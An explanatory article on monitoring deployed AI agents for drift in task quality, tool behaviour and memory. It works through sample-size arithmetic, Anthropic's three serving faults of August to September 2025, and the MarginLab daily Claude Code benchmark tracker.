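# Drift monitoring for deployed AI agents: task quality, tool behaviour and memory retrieval

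## What can drift in a deployed agent, and how a monitor notices

Drift monitoring checks whether a deployed AI system still does its work as well as it did at some earlier time that its operators trust. It began with statistical models that predict a single thing, such as a diagnosis. An AI agent has more parts. A language model works in a loop, calling tools (such as a search, a database query or a payment) and reading the results until it has finished the task. Software called the harness supplies the model's instructions, defines its tools, manages how much of the conversation it can see and sets its defaults. Any of these parts can change after launch, and so can the world in which the agent works.

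Drift is a change over time in what a deployed system receives, does or produces, relative to a stated baseline. The baseline is necessary because calling a system worse is meaningless without specifying the period it is being compared with.

Ordinary server monitoring misses much of this. Engineers writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) in August 2026 reported that the agents they had run in production for months rarely crashed. Instead, the agents looped, ran up costs and returned plausible but slightly wrong output. A server that returns a wrong refund decision in 1.2 seconds with a success status code looks healthy on every chart designed for web traffic.

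### One refund, step by step

A customer might tell an online shop's support agent that a kettle arrived broken and ask for a refund. The agent's trace records the model calls, tool calls, retrievals and results in that session, in order. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such records, publishes naming conventions for agents, which show roughly what a well-instrumented agent logs.

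The harness first assembles the prompt from its standing instructions, the tool definitions and the customer's message. Customers may begin to ask about different things, a colleague may edit the instructions, or a release may change a default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's version, the conversation's identifier, settings such as temperature, and token counts (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Recording the text of the instructions and messages is opt-in because it may contain personal data. If someone edits the instructions but forgets to update the version number, the only sign in a default trace may be a slightly different token count.

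Next the agent searches the shop's policy documents, usually by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The shop may rewrite a policy and leave the old version in the index along with the new one, or an engineer may replace the embedding model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for this step that identify the data source and give the number of results requested. Recording the query and the returned documents with their relevance scores is again opt-in.

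The next step, the model call, can change because the provider may serve a new version, or the same version with a fault in the serving software. The conventions have separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, because the two can differ. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), from the database vendor Greptime, gives the example of a request for gpt-4o answered by a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A serving fault that doesn't change the model's name won't appear in either field.

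The model now requests a tool call, such as an order lookup. The tool can slow down, fail or return its data in a new format, and the agent can start to choose a different tool or fill in the arguments differently. The trace records the tool's name, the call's duration and the class of any error, but it includes arguments and results only if that option is turned on. In a similar session described by Greptime, the model reads 1,523 tokens and writes 42 to request an order query. The tool runs, and a second model call reads 2,841 tokens and writes a 256-token reply. These token counts could be the same if the agent had looked up the wrong order.

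The agent issues the refund and answers the customer. The wording, length or promises in its answer can change from month to month, and a monitor can detect this only if the trace includes the output text.

Last, the agent may write a note to its own memory, for instance that a customer prefers refunds to replacements, and this note carries over into later sessions. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared tool calls made with no memories, neutral memories and biased memories, with five trials per scenario. It defined drift as the additional degradation caused by biased memories compared with neutral ones. Every model tested drifted, even when only a small fraction of the retrieved memories were biased. A note written in March can therefore lead the agent to mishandle a refund in June, and the June trace will not include the step that wrote the note. The CNCF engineers recommend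 keeping an append-only log of every memory operation alongside the tool calls.

The conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026), on the blog of the vendor TrueFoundry, noted that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release as of August 21. A team that upgrades its logging library may see a chart jump because a field has a new name.

### Inputs, correct answers and the system itself

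A little notation separates the possible causes of a decline. Let P(x) be the share of traffic that consists of requests of type x, and let f be the whole system, model and harness and tools together. The success rate is then

S = Σ P(x) · P(f(x) is correct | x).

S can fall because P(x) changes, because the correct answer for x changes, or because f changes.

Suppose the agent handles 95% of ordinary refunds correctly but only 70% of refunds for gifts, where the person who complains is not the person who paid. If gifts grow from 3% of requests to 20% in December, overall success falls from about 94% to 90% even though the agent has not changed. Machine-learning researchers call a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, covariate shift or virtual drift. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that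 a monitor can detect this without knowing any correct answers, because the requests look different.

If the shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, a return request on day 20 reads the same as it did last month, but the correct answer changes from yes to no. This is called real drift, or concept drift, and detecting it typically requires cases with known correct answers.

The classical terms for drift mostly describe changes in the data around a model. For agents, changes in f deserve equal attention, such as a new model version, a different tool timeout or an edited instruction. An operator who rents the model from a provider may never learn that f changed.

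The remedies also differ. The team can improve how the agent handles gifts, update the policy documents when the return window changes, or roll back a bad release. A new return window can also cause a false alarm. Many teams keep a probe set, a fixed collection of tasks with known answers that they rerun on a schedule. After the policy changes, an agent that correctly follows the new rule will fail a probe whose answer is based on the old one.

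### Speed and kind are separate

Cerqueira and colleagues define a drift by the point where it starts and the point where it is complete. In an abrupt drift the two coincide. In a gradual drift the old and new patterns coexist for a while and the new one takes a growing share, whereas in an incremental drift a single pattern evolves continuously. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) likewise treats the rate of change as a separate classification from what changes, and adds drifts that recur, as seasons do. Both distinctions carry over to the refund agent:

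| | Sudden | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **A component, release or setting** | A release cuts the order tool's timeout from 30 seconds to 5, and lookups begin to fail that afternoon | The order database grows for a year, and lookups take slightly longer each week |
| **Meaning or content** | The return window shortens overnight | Customers gradually come to write "return" when they want an exchange or store credit |

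Sudden operational drift is an abrupt change caused by a fault, release or setting in some component, with an identifiable start time. Slow semantic drift is a gradual change in the meaning or content of requests, answers or stored knowledge while every component works as built. Operational drift can also be slow, and semantic drift can also be sudden. A team that assumes every slow decline is semantic will overlook operational causes in the database.

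The speed of a drift affects how engineers can search for its cause. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) places a sudden drift at a precise timestamp and lists equipment failure among its examples. Engineers can compare that timestamp with a list of recent releases, but a slow drift has no single timestamp to compare. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) warned that a case following the new pattern is easy to mistake for random noise when a slow drift begins, and that a series of very small steps becomes visible only over a longer period.

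The length of the period also determines which changes an observer can see. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) observes that a larger window can hide patterns that smaller windows would separate. A two-day fault that cuts the success rate from 90% to 60% lowers a 30-day average by only two points. A daily chart makes that fault obvious, but day-to-day variation would hide a decline of half a point a week.

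### The parts of a monitor

Any monitor has a signal, a baseline, a comparison, an alarm threshold and a response. For the refund agent, the signal might be the share of sampled decisions that human reviewers approve, and the baseline might be that share in the four weeks after launch.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) states the comparison and threshold as a hypothesis test. M₀ is performance at the baseline, M₁ is performance now, and τ is the largest drop the operator will tolerate. The null hypothesis is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, and the monitor raises an alarm when a test statistic exceeds a critical value c. The choice of τ depends on how much harm a drop would do, which is a judgement about refunds, while c controls how often the alarm goes off by chance.

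The choice of baseline is more contentious. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends setting an initial baseline from two to four weeks of data on signals such as tool selection, escalation to humans and task completion. It then recommends a rolling baseline, with weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable ones. The reasoning is that normal behaviour shifts as an agent matures, so a monitor that keeps using the launch baseline will eventually flag every day as abnormal.

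A rolling baseline is sensible for traffic volume or tool use, but it can hide a slow decline in quality. If the success rate falls by half a percentage point every week, and a monitor compares each week with the average of the previous four, the difference is 1.25 points in week 10 and still 1.25 points in week 26, because the baseline falls too. Against a fixed baseline, a reference sample frozen at a known good time, the gap after 26 weeks is 13 points. AWS rightly warns that static thresholds miss gradual drift, but a rolling baseline can miss it too. An operator who wants to catch both kinds of change needs a rolling baseline for sudden changes, a fixed one for slow changes, and someone responsible for deciding when the fixed one is obsolete.

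How quickly a team should respond depends on the kind of drift. AWS sends performance anomalies to automated investigation, behavioural anomalies to human review and security anomalies to immediate escalation. The CNCF engineers found that a tight loop in a parallel agent can exhaust a budget in seconds, before any alert arrives, so they put hard caps on repeated calls and use alerts as a backup. They set alerts on aggregate metrics and use traces to find out what went wrong. A slow change in customers' vocabulary is less urgent, but it needs a person to read a sample of conversations every month or so.

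The measures of a drift monitor's performance are false alarms, missed drifts and delay. Using more data makes a detector more accurate but delays detection, and Cerqueira and colleagues say this trade-off depends on the application. To measure it, they had to shuffle real data streams and inject changes at known points, because it is typically unknown when drifts occurred in real data.

### Why correct labels are scarce

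For the refund agent, a label records whether the decision on a case was right or wrong. A wrongly refused customer may complain a week later, or may give up and shop elsewhere. A wrongly approved refund is discovered only if there is an audit. Researchers call the wait for a label "verification delay", and when it is long, nobody can monitor performance directly. Dolin and colleagues write that labels for clinical prediction models are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

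Operators therefore watch proxies, which are signals that they can collect immediately and that should change when quality changes. These can include the mix of topics in incoming requests, the rate of escalation to humans, repeat contacts within a week, tool errors and retrieval scores. Operators can also use scores from a judge, a language model that grades another model's output, but the judge makes errors too.

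Proxies can raise false alarms and miss real drops in quality. A new product line changes the topics customers raise but may do no harm. If the return window shortens and the agent keeps applying the old one, the requests, tool calls and retrieval scores look the same as before, and customers who receive refunds they were not entitled to have no reason to complain. A probe set has known answers, so it can be graded without waiting, but it covers only the tasks in it. People still have to grade some live cases to check the proxies.

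### How many graded cases a drop requires

Suppose reviewers grade n randomly chosen cases and the true success rate is p. The observed rate scatters around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.9 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.03, so about one sample in twenty will differ from 90% by roughly six points or more even when nothing is wrong.

To detect a drop, the monitor needs a threshold that chance rarely crosses and a real drop usually does. The conventional choice puts the threshold 1.96 standard errors below a known baseline p, which corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. For a real drop to cross that line 80% of the time (statisticians call this 80% power), the new rate must lie a further 0.84 standard errors down. The drop d must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, and since 2.8² = 7.84,

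n = 7.84 · p(1 − p)/d².

For a fall from 90% to 85%, this gives 7.84 × 0.09/0.0025, or about 282 graded cases. This is slightly too low, because results vary more at 85% than at 90%. Allowing for that raises the figure to about 315. If the baseline is also estimated from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 680 cases, more than twice as many. Similar cases, such as ten complaints about one faulty batch of kettles, provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases.

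Because the size of the drop is squared in the denominator, halving it quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. A two-point drop needs 1,764 cases and a one-point drop needs 7,056. At 40 graded cases a day, detecting a five-point drop takes a week and detecting a one-point drop takes nearly six months. Charts that accumulate evidence over days make better use of the same data than a series of separate comparisons, but they are still limited by the number of labels.

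Measuring success separately for each slice of traffic (a subset with a shared property) helps more. Suppose a fault affects only the 5% of requests that one type of server handles, and cuts their success rate by 20 points. The overall rate falls by one point, which takes 7,056 graded cases to detect. Within the affected slice, the formula gives about 18, a rough figure at so small a size, and a random sample of 360 requests would contain about that many. Dolin and colleagues likewise note that an average across patients can mask a decline in a subgroup. This method works only if the trace has a field for server type. Testing more slices also produces more false alarms, since twenty tests a day at the 5% level produce an average of one a day.

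### What NIST found about current practice

The broadest recent survey of how far organisations monitor deployed AI is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on a review of 87 papers, with a cutoff in June 2025, and on three virtual workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and a larger one with 157 attendees. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into themes. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations are near-verbatim notes.

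The report sorts monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers the system's quality and transparency for its users. The other three categories are security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

Rao and colleagues distinguish gaps, which are neglected areas, from barriers, which are known obstacles. For functionality monitoring, they list detecting drift and the lack of good ground-truth data as barriers, and setting baselines and thresholds as a gap. Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale and whether anyone had established performance baselines. One said it was unclear what the plan is once an anomaly is detected.

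Fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure appears to hinder operational monitoring. For example, many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Greptime describes how the agent and the tool server would each produce a trace, with nothing to link the two. Newer conventions link the traces, provided both sides pass along a shared identifier.

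The report lists only open questions about when to monitor, such as whether to do so on a schedule, after events, or both. Sample size gives part of the answer, because checking more often than graded cases arrive adds little.

This is a catalogue of what practitioners and researchers find difficult. It does not measure how many organisations monitor their systems or test which methods work. Its evidence on drift is thin. It consists of a short paragraph based on participants' questions and on Dolin and colleagues, who explicitly exclude language models from their analysis. They cite one figure on adoption, from a review of medical tools, which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare products registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

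The boundary between functionality and operational monitoring is also somewhat doubtful, and the report acknowledges that its categories overlap. A fault in the serving infrastructure can lower the quality of answers while latency and uptime stay normal. If separate teams monitor the servers and the answers, the team monitoring the answers sees a decline it can't explain, because the server team sees nothing wrong.

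## Claude, August to September 2025: three serving faults that routine tests missed

Between August 5 and mid-September 2025, three faults in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse, although the servers kept responding normally. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, gives the dates and causes. All three faults were sudden operational drift, but the first ran for 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix.

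| Fault | Start | Models | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for long contexts | August 5, much worse from August 29 | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from September 4 |
| Corrupted tokens | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 28 for the Opus models, September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong results when selecting the likeliest tokens | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

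The routing fix took longest to reach customers using Claude through Amazon Bedrock. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates its completion there to September 18.

Users learned of the faults in stages. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) preserves an August 29 notice that covered only Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. Anthropic blamed an update to its inference stack, the software that runs the models, for 56.5 hours of lower quality, malformed responses and trouble with tool calls. The dates match those of the corrupted-token fault. If this was the same fault, Sonnet 4 still had it for five days after Anthropic rolled back the update for Opus 4.1. A September 9 entry in Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), describes two further faults, one in Sonnet 4 and one in both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic was still investigating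 complaints about Opus 4.1 at that point.

### Requests on the wrong servers

In August Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens, and had configured some servers for it. From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic didn't explain why the long-context configuration gave worse answers to short requests, or how much worse they were.

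About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This is compatible with a much lower rate per request, because a heavy user takes the same small risk many times. If each of m independent routing decisions goes wrong with probability q, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

At q = 0.8%, 45 decisions bring this chance to 30%. At q = 16%, two decisions bring it to just under 30%. An agent can make this many decisions quickly because it calls the model again after each tool result. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) used the same formula for Microsoft's data-centre networks, where one request can fan out to many servers and is then very likely to cross a switch that is silently dropping data.

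The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 messages each, and 0.8% of the messages, 800 in all, go to the wrong server. With independent routing, about 55% of users would get at least one bad answer, and most of those would get only one or two. With completely sticky routing, eight users would get 100 bad answers each and find Claude close to unusable, while the other 992 would get none. The average is the same in both cases. Anthropic's actual routing was in between, and the company described the reports it received as confusing and contradictory.

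### How a large loss disappears in an average

If a fault affects a share s of requests and lowers their success rate by δ, the overall success rate falls by s × δ. Suppose misrouted requests succeed 20 percentage points less often. The overall rate then falls by 0.16 points if they make up 0.8% of traffic, and by 3.2 points if they make up 16%.

With p = 0.6, a plausible success rate on fairly hard coding tasks, the sample-size formula 7.84 × p(1 − p)/d² gives these requirements:

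| Cases graded | Drop to detect | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| All Sonnet 4 requests, 0.8% misrouted | 0.16 points | 735,000 |
| All Sonnet 4 requests, 16% misrouted | 3.2 points | about 1,840 |
| Misrouted requests only | 20 points | 47 |

No evaluation team grades 735,000 coding tasks to check one model. Even the 1,840 cases needed for the worst hour would have to be collected around that hour, because the rate was lower before and after it.

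A random sample large enough to contain 47 misrouted requests is much smaller, at about 5,900 requests when 0.8% are misrouted and about 290 when 16% are. If s is the share of requests misrouted, the sample needed to detect a fault grows with 1/s² in the overall average, but with 1/s among the misrouted requests alone. If an operator can send test tasks directly to each type of server, the number needed doesn't depend on s. About 94 tasks on each type would be enough to compare the two if the normal success rate is also uncertain.

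These figures assume that cases are independent. Sticky routing breaks that assumption, so 47 messages from one affected session provide far less information than 47 messages from separate sessions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured a similar effect on a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the test would need roughly nine times as many questions to reach the precision it appeared to have. For an agent, it's safer to sample one task from each of many sessions than many tasks from a few.

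Splitting monitoring data by server type is the right way to isolate the misrouting. For the other two faults, the right split is by hardware platform, because both arose on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, while Anthropic also serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The misrouting rate also varied by sales channel. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A Vertex customer who compared experiences with a Claude Code user would have had good reason to doubt that anything was wrong.

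Monitoring may also need to separate requests by feature. *Incident History*, a third-party copy of Claude's status log, lists a ten-hour fault in April 2026 that reduced quality only for requests that required certain output structures. Charts of quality by server, version or platform could all have missed it.

### Corrupted tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. On August 25, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers, and a performance optimisation began occasionally giving high probabilities to tokens that rarely fit the context. A few users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

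Of the three faults, this was the easiest to recognise from a single answer. Without a reference answer, a program can look for Thai characters in the reply to an English question or check whether generated code parses. For an agent, the equivalent is the share of tool calls that the harness rejects as malformed. These checks take little enough computation to run on every response, so the sample sizes above are no longer an obstacle. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. That test alone would miss a wrong token that is an ordinary English word.

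### A compiler bug behind an older workaround

The history of the third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the model should always take the most probable one. The engineers added a workaround.

By August 2025, Anthropic's engineers had traced the problem to rounding. The model computes its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but XLA, the compiler that translates the model's code into TPU instructions, may run some steps in 32 bits because the chip's vector processor natively uses that precision. In the 16-bit format, probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4010 both round to about 0.4004 and tie, whereas in 32 bits the second is larger. Two steps that use different precisions can therefore rank different tokens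 first, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from consideration.

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example from Google, where XLA is developed. A program was meant to round numbers to 16 bits and subtract the rounded values from the originals to obtain the rounding errors. The compiler kept everything in 32 bits and skipped the rounding, so all 131,072 results were zero.

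On August 26, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a different operation that quickly finds the k most probable tokens.

The approximate method in *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022), designed for TPUs, divides the candidates into L bins, keeps the best one in each bin and then sorts those it kept. It loses a good candidate only if a better one falls into the same bin. The paper gives the expected share of the true top k that survives as ((L − 1)/L)^(k−1), so about 760 bins are enough to keep 95% of the top 40 on average. The best candidate overall is always the best in its bin, so a correct implementation always keeps the top token and can lose only tokens further down the list, where the loss hardly matters.

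The compiled code broke that guarantee by returning completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and model configurations. Cano and colleagues describe a comparable bug in a top-k sort over small batches. The compiler split a list of 1,024 items across the chip's 128 lanes and used the wrong formula to recover each item's original position. The third item in the fourth lane was originally at position 259, counting from zero, but the faulty formula gives 26. The code runs without an error and returns a valid position that holds the wrong item.

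Anthropic's bug was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before and after and whether debugging tools were on. Cano and colleagues found a likely reason for this kind of behaviour. The compiler fuses many operations into one block of code, and an engineer who splits the block to inspect it changes how the chip stores and rounds the intermediate values, which can make the bug disappear. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. It then switched to exact top-k after finding that it was no longer much slower.

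Roune, who led software for an earlier generation of Google's TPUs, calls this an "intermittent correctness bug" and considers it the worst kind because it produces no error and may not occur during testing. A single pass of XLA's test suite already ran well over a million test executions, according to Cano and colleagues, but they still got more than 142 compiler bugs fixed, most of them silent numerical errors. They found many of the bugs by comparing the outputs of the same operation under different compiler settings.

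### Why evaluations and canary releases missed the faults

Before fully releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and deployed the change to a small "canary" group. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which didn't capture the problems users were reporting.

Ten months earlier, Miller, who works at Anthropic, had shown how to calculate that noise. In one of his examples, an evaluation with 198 questions, each answered once by both versions, can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points. Ten answers per question reduce that minimum to 7.5 points, still more than twice the 3.2-point drop assumed above for the worst hour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance on the smallest change that would alter an engineering decision, and making the evaluation large enough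 to detect it. A team that does this will at least know how large a drop its evaluation could miss, such as one of up to 7.5 points in Miller's ten-answer example.

Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, which Anthropic gave as one reason its evaluations looked normal. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) examined one way this happens, using computation faults in language models. A fault in the middle of a long answer affects a single step, and if the chosen token stays the same, the rest of the answer is usually unaffected. If the token changes, a coding agent may write a syntax error, read the error message and correct it. The task still passes but takes extra steps. Evaluations that count only completed tasks miss those steps, so it's worth recording retries and tokens per task as well.

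In principle, a canary release should keep a fault in a new version from being diluted by traffic to the old one. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a release that fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic. The overall error rate rises by one percentage point, which can look like ordinary noise, but charting each version separately shows the problem clearly. That example relies on error codes, whereas Claude's faults produced well-formed responses with wrong content. A canary for an agent therefore needs graded tasks in both the canary and control groups. Even then, a fault that affects one canary request in a hundred is diluted again within the canary group.

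A load balancing change made the misrouting worse, and a team that runs quality checks only for new model code wouldn't think to run them for that. Google attributes most of its incidents to releases of code or configuration. It also warns against comparing the whole service before and after a change, because usage varies so much over time. The load balancing change came on August 29, the Friday before a US holiday weekend, so traffic over the following days would have looked unusual anyway. Comparing two groups of servers during the same hours avoids this problem. Sticky routing helps because it tends to keep a whole session in one group.

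InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who noted an apparent absence of unit tests and objected that Anthropic's planned fixes relied on evaluations. His criticism is fair for the top-k bug, because engineers can use random lists, without a language model, to check that the largest number in a list appears in the output. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* presents a way to find rare failures of this kind with far less computing. But the test has to run on code compiled as it is in production, since the surrounding operations affected the result. It also would not have caught the misrouting, where each server may have worked exactly as configured.

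### Complaints as a signal

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Huang and colleagues call this pattern gray failure, in which a system's users can see that it is unhealthy but its own monitors show no problem. In one of their cases from Microsoft's cloud, virtual machines lost their network connections while the monitor kept receiving a healthy signal by another path, and recovery began only when a customer complained.

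The number of complaints alone is a poor signal of whether a model has degraded. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, observed that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, and Anthropic couldn't at first tell the August reports from normal variation in feedback. When reports jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Some users suspected that Anthropic was degrading its models to save money, but the company denied it.

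Recording which server answered each request would have made the same complaints far more useful. Suppose a normal week brings 1,000 complaints, and a misrouted request is four times as likely as any other to cause one. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the total rises to about 1,024, an increase smaller than the usual random variation of about 32. But the long-context servers would account for 32 of those complaints, compared with the 8 expected from their share of traffic. Analysts should count users rather than messages, because with sticky routing one angry customer could produce the whole excess.

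This comparison needs only a server label and a timestamp. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly those users haven't submitted as feedback, and this slowed the search for examples. Engineers would still need some conversations to reproduce a bug, but they could decide which servers to examine first without reading any.

### Which remedies fit which faults

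Anthropic announced several changes, and they match the failures unevenly:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Fault it could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations that better separate working from broken implementations | Noisy evaluations | The top-k bug, and perhaps the corrupted tokens |
| Continuous quality evaluations on production systems | Tests that don't pass through live routing | The misrouting, if results are split by server type |
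| A test for unexpected characters | No check for a visible symptom | The corrupted tokens, in part |
| Tools for investigating user feedback while protecting privacy | Limits on reading sessions | None by itself, but faster diagnosis of all three |

The condition on the production evaluations is important because test tasks sent through the ordinary router would reach the wrong servers only 0.8% of the time, and a team that averaged the results would again need 735,000 of them. Anthropic also named not linking complaints to recent releases as one of its failures, but nothing on the announced list directly does this. A shared timeline showing every deployment and configuration change alongside complaints by server type would be a modest addition. It would need to cover the agent's harness too, since changes to default settings, context handling and instructions made Claude Code worse again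 in spring 2026.

Customers can't see server labels, but they can test the service from outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months by requesting a single token and the probabilities behind it, and found 37 suspected changes. Monitoring one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year, against $332 for a method based on benchmark questions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case where the customer sees only the text, and lists routing errors like Anthropic's among the changes worth catching. At the August 5 rate, an hourly check would have reached the wrong Sonnet 4 servers about once every five days, and an odd reading that rare is easy to dismiss. At the peak, it would have reached them about every six hours. These methods also detect that something changed without showing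 whether the work got worse. After Anthropic's report, the outside tracker MarginLab set out to measure that by running the same coding tasks every day.

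## Running the same coding tasks every day: the MarginLab tracker

The most direct way to find out whether a model has changed is to ask it the same questions on different dates. Researchers did this with ChatGPT in 2023, and their critics' objections apply to every tracker built since.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. One task in the first version of the study was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

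All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) ran the same models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They interpreted this to mean that neither version could really test for primes and that only the default guess had changed. They distinguished capability, what a model can do if someone prompts it well, from behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. Companies seldom repeat the expensive training that gives a model its capabilities, but they fine-tune its behaviour regularly.

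Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites. On the mixed set, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 labelled nearly 99% of the numbers composite, which scores about 50% on a balanced set. The March GPT-4's 84.0% is harder to explain by guessing, but the two teams used very different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor. A model can classify many of those correctly from simple cues, such as the final zero in 16,450.

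Much of the fall came from the June version not following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. Its answers averaged four characters, compared with 638 in March. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so writing out its reasoning added 24 points. The instruction made no difference to the June version's score.

The distinction between capability and behaviour matters less to someone running an agent than to someone studying models. If an update makes an agent ignore part of its prompt, its work gets worse even if a better prompt would fix it, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warned that such changes break products. The choice of test questions still matters a lot, because if every correct answer is "yes", a lower score could mean either that the model has lost skill or that it now guesses "no" by default.

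Chen and colleagues compared only two dates, but *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 language benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. DailyBench, a 2025 project, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

### What MarginLab runs

MarginLab's tracker gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark released by Scale AI. Each task is a real software repository with a problem to fix, and automated tests check whether the fix works. The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. MarginLab selected a subset it considers resistant to contamination, meaning the model is unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

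The tracker uses the ordinary Claude Code client, with no custom harness. MarginLab always installs the latest release and uses the best current model, according to its methodology as quoted by qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. The score therefore covers what a customer gets, including the client's instructions, its tools and Anthropic's servers, but it can't show which of these changed. A second daily run with a frozen version of the client would help. If both scores fell, the cause would probably be the model or its servers. If only the updated client's score fell, the cause would probably be the client.

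MarginLab reports daily, weekly and monthly pass rates. A later version of the tracker, described in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, also shows tokens, cost, running time and the number of tool calls. These can reveal extra work that the pass rate does not measure.

### The January 2026 alert

In late January 2026, the tracker showed a monthly pass rate of 54% over 655 runs, against a baseline of 58%. In *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a post on the forum Hacker News, qwesr123 announced a statistically significant drop of about four points. The monthly rate covered less than a full month, since the chart began on January 8 and 655 runs amount to about 13 days at 50 a day.

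A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied in the discussion that a harness fault had appeared on January 26 and that Anthropic had rolled it back on January 28. He didn't say what the fault did.

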